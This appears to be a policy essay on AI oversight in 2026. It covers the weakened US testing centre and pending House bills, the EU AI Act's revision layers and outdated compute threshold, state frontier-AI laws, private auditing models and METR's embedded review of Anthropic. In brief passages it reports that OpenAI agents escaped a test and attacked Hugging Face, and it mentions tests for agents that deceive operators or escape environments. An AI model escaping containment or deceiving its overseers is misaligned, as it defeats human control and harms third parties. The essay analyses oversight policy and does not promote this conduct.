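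Lawyers who advise AI companies treated the order as more than an invitation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but said it created significant institutional machinery. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said it might become a foundation for stronger federal oversight and advised developers to consider the 30 days when planning releases. WilmerHale expected parts of it to appear in government contracts. A company that sells to the government has reason to cooperate even where no law requires it, and in September a White House request was apparently enough to make Anthropic withhold models from British testers.

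The administration finished the framework on 3 August, only two months after the order. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start to use it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Few legislatures could have produced a testing scheme that quickly, but a legislature would have had to publish it.

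### No director, no reports and a line to the White House

The centre lost two directors in 2026 while the security agencies were gaining responsibilities. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In an Associated Press article of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new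 Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his scientific advisers.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The centre ranks low in the federal government, under the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. An office in the White House can get the attention of the president and the security agencies within a day. Britain moved its institute closer to the Prime Minister in the same year, for similar reasons.

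Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the technology industry, which it has largely trusted to police itself. Officials who expect White House pressure might also soften their reports without being asked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

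The centre would have a better claim to the promised benefits if the arrangement were in writing. An informal reporting line gives it no right to be heard or to receive a larger budget, and the next chief of staff can end it. The evidence does not show, however, that the White House silenced the centre. The reports had stopped by August, and the Associated Press described the reporting line only as recent, so the reports may well have stopped before it began. If the centre had a duty to publish its results, outsiders could at least see when a report was missing.

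### Authorising and appropriating

Congress normally sets up and funds an agency in two stages. An authorising law creates the agency, describes its tasks and often states how much Congress may give it. An appropriations act then provides the money, usually for a single fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. Congress can appropriate the whole authorised sum, part of it or nothing.

The executive branch set up the centre, and it still has no law formally authorising it, as FedScoop noted. But Congress appropriated up to $10 million for NIST to spend on it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

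A bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said in committee on 25 June that this was "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

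The Associated Press comparison implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. A budget of $20 million would give the American centre about a quarter of that, and $100 million would put it ahead. A separate House draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for three years and override many state AI laws. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, as the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* points out about the $20 million.

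In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, asked the administration to ensure that the centre had the budget and expertise to keep pace with frontier models. Their letter, which accompanies the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, went to the White House science office and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force on super intelligence.

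### What the House bill would settle

The bill that contains the $20 million is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the version that the committee adopted before it voted on other amendments. It would establish the centre within NIST by statute, under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. (The entry for the table of contents still has the second one.)

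The centre would have a legal duty to evaluate AI systems, including foreign ones, for risks to national and economic security, and to support voluntary standards. It would also have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. The director would have a right to take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would formalise the access that supporters of the informal reporting line hope for, while keeping the centre in the Commerce Department.

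The bill avoids fixing technical details. It gives the centre 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers and lets the director update the definition whenever necessary. An earlier draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) limited most testing to "frontier" systems, but the substitute covers any system whose capabilities matter for national or economic security. According to its record of the session, the House Science Committee then added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

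The bill would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 technical experts more than the usual civil service scales allow, up to the vice president's salary. The centre could employ other staff on normal terms. Fifteen is still few compared with the hundred or more technical staff at the British institute. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the 15-person cap but withdrew that too.

The bill leaves the centre's main weaknesses in place. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. Information that a company shared with the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and no federal, state or local authority could use it to regulate that company's related activities. These protections should encourage companies to be open with the centre, but if a company showed it evidence of a serious danger, a regulator would have to find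 that evidence again by other means.

The bill would make publication optional, so the centre could stay as silent as it was in the autumn of 2026. Anything it did publish would go through NIST's normal internal review only as far as the director considered practicable. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill neither sets a term of office nor limits the reasons for dismissal, so the events of April could happen again under the new law.

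The section that creates the centre would also lapse five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill requires annual reports to Congress on the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and the new capabilities it expects, so legislators would have some evidence when deciding on renewal. But the centre would need a vote in Congress to continue existing, which it does not need now. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

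The committee approved the bill 29–0 a week after Obernolte introduced it. In mid-November, that vote was still the latest action listed on the American Institute of Physics' bill page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). On METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown about two and a half times between the vote and mid-November.

The bill will lapse unless the full House, the Senate and the president approve it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier bill to set up such a centre, with $10 million, lapsed the same way. The Congressional Budget Office sent Congress its cost estimate for that bill, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

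Support for legislation has grown since the summer's accidents. In September, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on an AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Twenty-six members of the House, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and innovation in November (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

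### Rival designs for federal power

Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a Senate bill, S. 3952, that would establish the centre in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the six-point plan she had proposed by October, which goes considerably further but has no legislative text yet. Under the plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. Government and independent testers would test the models continuously, and auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks to the public and report serious incidents, including cases in which an AI system improved itself in unsafe ways.

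An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested dividing the tests by expertise. Government specialists might examine whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while independent testers could study whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would ease the centre's staff shortage and leave the most secret work to people with security clearances. The plan does not yet specify who would enforce the standards or how, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation.

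In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls on Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, to place evaluators inside the companies and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would require developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

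The waiting period addresses companies' internal use of new models, which the June order misses. The order's 30 days come before public release, but a company can use a new model for its own research long before then. If the main danger is that AI speeds up AI development, a test just before release may come too late.

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who would test | Power to stop a model |
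|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Federal agencies, led by the security agencies | None |
| House bill | No | The centre | None |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Government and independent testers | Undecided |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | Outside testers, with evaluators inside companies | Government could block risky training |

David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a new rival. Anthropic would also strongly influence the technical rules.

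But the plan would bind Anthropic as well, and a government that could stop a training run could seriously harm the company. Congress could spare small competitors by applying the duties only to frontier developers, though a company close to the limit would still worry about crossing it. Industry also has influence without a law. If the reports about the May order are right, a few telephone calls were enough to delay it, including one from Sacks. A federal agency that makes binding rules must normally publish a draft and respond to significant comments, which at least makes lobbying easier to see.

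### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body to advise its members on technology, by statute in 1972, and later closed it despite its firm legal basis. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The office had two of the features that Lewis associates with long life, a founding law and a balance between parties. Over two decades it produced several hundred reports. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) describes how the office learned to stay neutral among the many members of Congress it served.

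In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised to shrink the government and looked for savings in Congress's own budget. The office cost about $22 million a year, and some members complained that its reports took too long to be useful in a debate. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995. Congress did not repeal the 1972 act, so the office still has a legal basis but no staff. Congress could have revived it just by funding it again, but later attempts failed.

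The office is an imperfect comparison for the centre because it worked only for Congress and had few supporters elsewhere, while OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may help in a budget fight, but the centre would be in an awkward position if it needed the companies it tests to defend its budget. Both budgets are small by federal standards, so cutting them saves little but also provokes little resistance.

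A statute would protect the centre from a commerce secretary who wanted to abolish it or take away its main tasks. It could go further than the House bill, for example by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its evaluations, except for secrets that would help an attacker. A later president who wanted to silence the centre would then have to persuade Congress or openly break the law. A statute would not help if Congress stopped funding the centre, and a later Congress that wanted it back would have to build a new team.

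## The European Union: a regulator whose law provides for its own revision

The European Union has the binding law that Britain and the United States lack. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them and lets officials demand access to the models. The Act also provides several ways to revise its rules without passing another law. Officials have used some of these quickly. But they have left the Act's best-known number, a threshold for the computation used to train a model, at its 2023 level, although experts and governments have asked for an update.

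### Which rules can change, and how quickly

The older part of the Act covers uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as unfairly scoring people, and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. The newer part covers general-purpose models, whose developers must all keep certain documents and have a copyright policy. If a model carries "systemic risk", meaning its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

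These duties are in the legislative text, but much of the detail is in other documents, which fewer people have to approve.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | The European Commission (the EU's executive) proposes; the European Parliament and the Council of member governments must agree | Over three years for the Act, eight months for its first amendment |
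| Delegated acts, which alter details that the Act names | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months for objections |
| Technical standards | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | Several years so far |
| Codes of practice | Companies and outside experts, with the Commission's AI Office | About ten months for the first code on general-purpose models |
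| Guidelines | The Commission alone | No fixed period |

The layers also differ in legal force. A delegated act is binding. A company may ignore a technical standard, but if it follows one that the Commission has officially recognised, regulators presume that it complies with the law. Guidelines only explain how the Commission reads the Act, and a court may read it differently.

Parliament and the Council kept some control over delegated acts. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, either can block a delegated act within three months or extend that period by another three. A delegated act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. On METR's trend, AI time horizons would roughly triple in those six months, so even delegated acts are slow compared with the technology.

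The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also revoke the power at any time. The American House bill has the opposite default, expiry unless Congress votes to renew.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk category, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform on decimal numbers. A common approximation for the number of operations is

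6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

Computation has practical advantages as a criterion. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Computation is also expensive, so the threshold spares small developers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats computation as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Regulators still depend on developers' own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points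 out.

A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated because developers buy more computing power and learn to use it better. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would have an equally able successor in 2026 that took only 1.25 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, models no longer considered advanced exceed it. Developers have also begun to spend more computation on letting a finished model reason at length, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

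Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They also examined a threshold set at one-tenth the size of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, that threshold would cover a much steadier number of models, around 14 to 16 new ones a year.

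Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If it is meant to single out the most advanced models, it has to rise as they improve. The Act's definition supports this purpose, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). But if the threshold is meant to catch every model that could, for example, help somebody make a pathogen, the arrival of stronger models is no reason to raise it, because the weaker ones remain just as dangerous, and better training methods are a reason to lower it.

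### Has the Commission changed it?

Under *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But the Act sets no formula or date for doing so, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member governments on an update that September, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In October the Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside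 experts that proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed itself by the following April, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The amending law of July 2026 did not change the threshold, which appears to have been the same in September. If the Commission had sent a delegated act to Parliament and the Council at the time of the planned briefing, the act would have taken effect by March 2026 at the latest, unless one of them had blocked it.

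The Commission could reasonably hesitate to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because companies plan around a known number and the change would release some capable models from the stricter duties. It could publish a decision to keep 10^25 on those grounds. Without such a decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission considers the number correct or has put off an awkward choice.

The Commission can use criteria in an annex to the Act to designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein biology model that took about 10^24 operations to train.

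To designate a model, though, officials have to find it, examine it and defend their decision, whereas a presumption based on computation applies automatically. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the threshold would therefore matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. That makes an outdated threshold harder to excuse.

### The AI Office and the scientific panel

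The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It is a department of the Commission, so it has no board or budget of its own, and the Commission also promotes European industry. The Commission could reorganise the office, much as Burnham moved the British institute, but someone would still have to enforce the Act. Repealing the Act would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which a single national election is very unlikely to bring about.

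The office had about 140 staff in spring 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Britain's institute, which has no enforcement role, has over a hundred technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

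Since 2 August 2026 these officials have had powers that neither the British institute nor the American centre has. They can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a problem (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

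Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act may not cover every unreleased model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research could argue that the Act does not yet apply. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September, would probably also fall outside the Act.

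The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can make a company that has broken the rules pay for the investigation, and they must publish their decisions on non-compliance. The amendment also entitles the office to "adequate resources", which may give it a legal argument for more staff. But the amendment gives no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process, so the office has no guarantee of getting them.

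A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or belongs in the systemic-risk category, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then decide whether to evaluate or designate the model. This lets people outside the Commission prompt a review without waiting for a scheduled date. But the panel first met almost two years after the Act came into force, only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

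The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, and it must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The yearly reviews could be useful, but the full reports will come too rarely to keep the technical rules up to date.

### The Code of Practice

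The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks but does not explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do so. Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. They began in autumn 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its three chapters cover documentation, copyright, and safety and security. Under the last, developers of the most advanced models should define levels of risk in advance, test their models against them and report the results to the AI Office.

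Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, are still bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

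The code can change without a vote in Parliament, and the signatories meet in a taskforce with the Commission to work on it. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal from the taskforce's third meeting. Developers would forecast when a future model might exceed the highest level of risk any of their existing models had reached. The Commission might combine these forecasts across the industry, which would give officials some warning before their tests became too easy.

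The companies also have more influence over this layer than over any other. They know the technology, they sit on the taskforce, and they can threaten to withdraw from a voluntary code. The main safeguard is the Commission's own assessment of whether the code covers the legal duties. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act but requires it to publish that assessment. The Commission could still pass a weak code to keep the signatories, but critics could at least read its reasoning.

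### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier approach had been "very cooperative" but that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported that the Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

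On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

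That is not much enforcement, but four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will stand up in court. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the Commission had announced it would start with technical discussions and turn to formal powers if those failed. This approach suits a small office that needs engineers to speak openly. It also makes progress hard to judge from outside, because the public record is the same whether or not the private discussions work.

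The escape of OpenAI's agents in July exposed a more immediate weakness. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. By then, developers had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to. It is also unclear whether the requirement covered an incident that began inside a developer's own test.

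### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The Commission's proposal for the Act in April 2021 regulated uses of AI and had no special regime for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They added a regime for these models, including the compute threshold, and reached agreement in December 2023. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the result as a parallel regime that could tie the law to one way of building AI. Even so, the legislators responded to a technology that changed while they worked, and the Act still came into force within three and a half years of the proposal.

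Preparations for the rules on high-risk uses then fell behind schedule. The rules require companies, for example, to make a system accurate and robust, but leave it to technical standards to specify how. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to produce these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. By March 2026, seven months after their own deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcement.

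On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, as part of a package of simplifications called the digital omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) traces the package to calls from national leaders for a more competitive economy. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have applied.

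| Rule | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

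The Commission first wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty. Companies are also well represented in standards committees, and fixed dates prevent slow work there from directly postponing the law. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

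### Adaptation or delay?

The rules for general-purpose models are evidence that layered law works. Legislators added them during negotiations, experts turned them into a code within a year, and both the duties and the enforcement powers started on schedule. The omnibus shows that the EU can amend a major law in eight months. Besides postponing deadlines, it added a ban in response to the spread of "nudification" apps. It also gave the bodies that certify AI systems a new classification with a category for emerging technologies, including AI agents, and the Commission can amend the classification by delegated act.

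Sceptics can point to the same omnibus. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. People who want stricter regulation have reason to be disappointed too. The first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and authorities, and legislators had learned nothing new about AI that made the duties unnecessary. If METR's trend continues, time horizons would grow about twentyfold during the 16-month postponement.

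The sceptics are right about the high-risk rules, but their argument is much weaker for frontier models, whose rules needed only one code and one central enforcer. The high-risk rules depended on a large set of standards and on authorities in 27 countries. A law with several layers can start only when every necessary layer is ready. Legislators who want a rule to apply on time should therefore check whether it can work without the standards, or fund the standards well before the deadline.

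The compute threshold is the best evidence against the optimists, because none of those obstacles applied to it. The Commission had the legal power to change the threshold, a procedure that takes three to six months, expert advice and requests from member governments, yet it appears not to have acted. Planned adaptation requires a deadline for deciding whether to revise a rule, as well as the power to revise it. The Act could require the Commission to review the threshold every six months and publish either a new number or its reasons for keeping the old one.

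## Private auditors under public supervision: American AI laws and the nuclear industry

The EU's AI Office began enforcing its law with only a small team to evaluate models. A government that cannot hire enough specialists can instead supervise private organisations that do the checking. Illinois has chosen a version of this approach for frontier AI developers, and a bill in the US Congress would extend it nationwide. In the American nuclear industry, private inspectors have worked alongside a public regulator since 1979.

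### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and published a fuller version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In the 2023 version, the government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It then licenses several private regulators, and each company in the field has to buy the services of one of them. The private regulator translates the goal into technical requirements, checks the company and penalises violations. To keep its licence, it must show the government that its methods achieve the goal.

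A private regulator could replace a test in the week it stopped working, without waiting for a legislature. It could pay market salaries, and it would have a commercial reason to develop better tools, because companies would prefer the regulator whose inspections took the least time and money. In theory, private regulators could not attract customers by being lenient, since all of them would have to meet the same public goal.

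That safeguard depends on the government being able to see whether a regulator meets the goal. It can count road accidents every month, but not AI catastrophes. Suppose the government accepts one catastrophe in every 1,000 years of a company's operation, while a careless private regulator allows one in every 100. If that regulator oversees five developers for five years, the chance that no catastrophe happens in those 25 company-years is

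0.99^25 ≈ 0.78

A careful regulator would have about a 98% chance of a clean record. The government would therefore usually renew both licences, even though one regulator had allowed ten times the acceptable risk. When disasters are rare, a government has to examine how the private regulators work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. Private bodies would certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and in return the law would protect those developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Several bodies would compete, partly to discover better ways of governing. But developers could choose among them, and might well prefer the one that scrutinized them least.

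### Three state laws

The state laws are much more modest than a regulatory market. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including whether they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits.

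Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the American executive order of June 2026 does not cover. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

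From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, such as the computation threshold. The European threshold has no such yearly deadline. But any change in California still has to pass the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the department bill large developers for the office's costs. The office can also issue regulations, so it can add detail without new legislation.

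The charge on developers protects the office from some of the budget fights that threaten the federal testing centre. It also means that a few very large companies pay for their own supervision. But New York sets the charge by law and the developers cannot withhold it, so they have less leverage over the office than they would over an auditor they hired themselves.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster that month, described it as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits are annual and start in 2028. The long lead time is understandable, because hardly anyone has experience of auditing a frontier developer. But if METR's trend continues, AI time horizons will grow 32-fold in the 18 months between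 the signature and the start of 2028, and another tenfold in the year between audits.

### The federal bill and the three-year override

Congress could replace much of this. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House draft that would give the testing centre $100 million a year. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an explanatory document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the resulting federal standards.

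The draft federal bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and they could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling.

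The argument for an override is that one competent federal audit system is better than several state ones, and that a developer cannot sensibly build a different model for each state. These points have some merit, but the states have acted while Congress has not, and if the override began before the federal audits worked, nobody would be checking developers in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by suspending each state duty only once the corresponding federal duty applied.

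On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to the June draft. It would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, and its requirements for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments would increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Like the bill on the testing centre, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The override of state laws is still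 only a proposal, so those laws remain in force.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

No law required METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, but it previews what such audits might achieve. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September, and in October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access".

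The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records on model training, computing power and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They did not test the unreleased models, and they neither requested nor received access to them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

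Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

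An outsider could not have learned this from Anthropic's product launches alone, because some of the most informative models were still internal to the company. The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in a confidential version that METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible.

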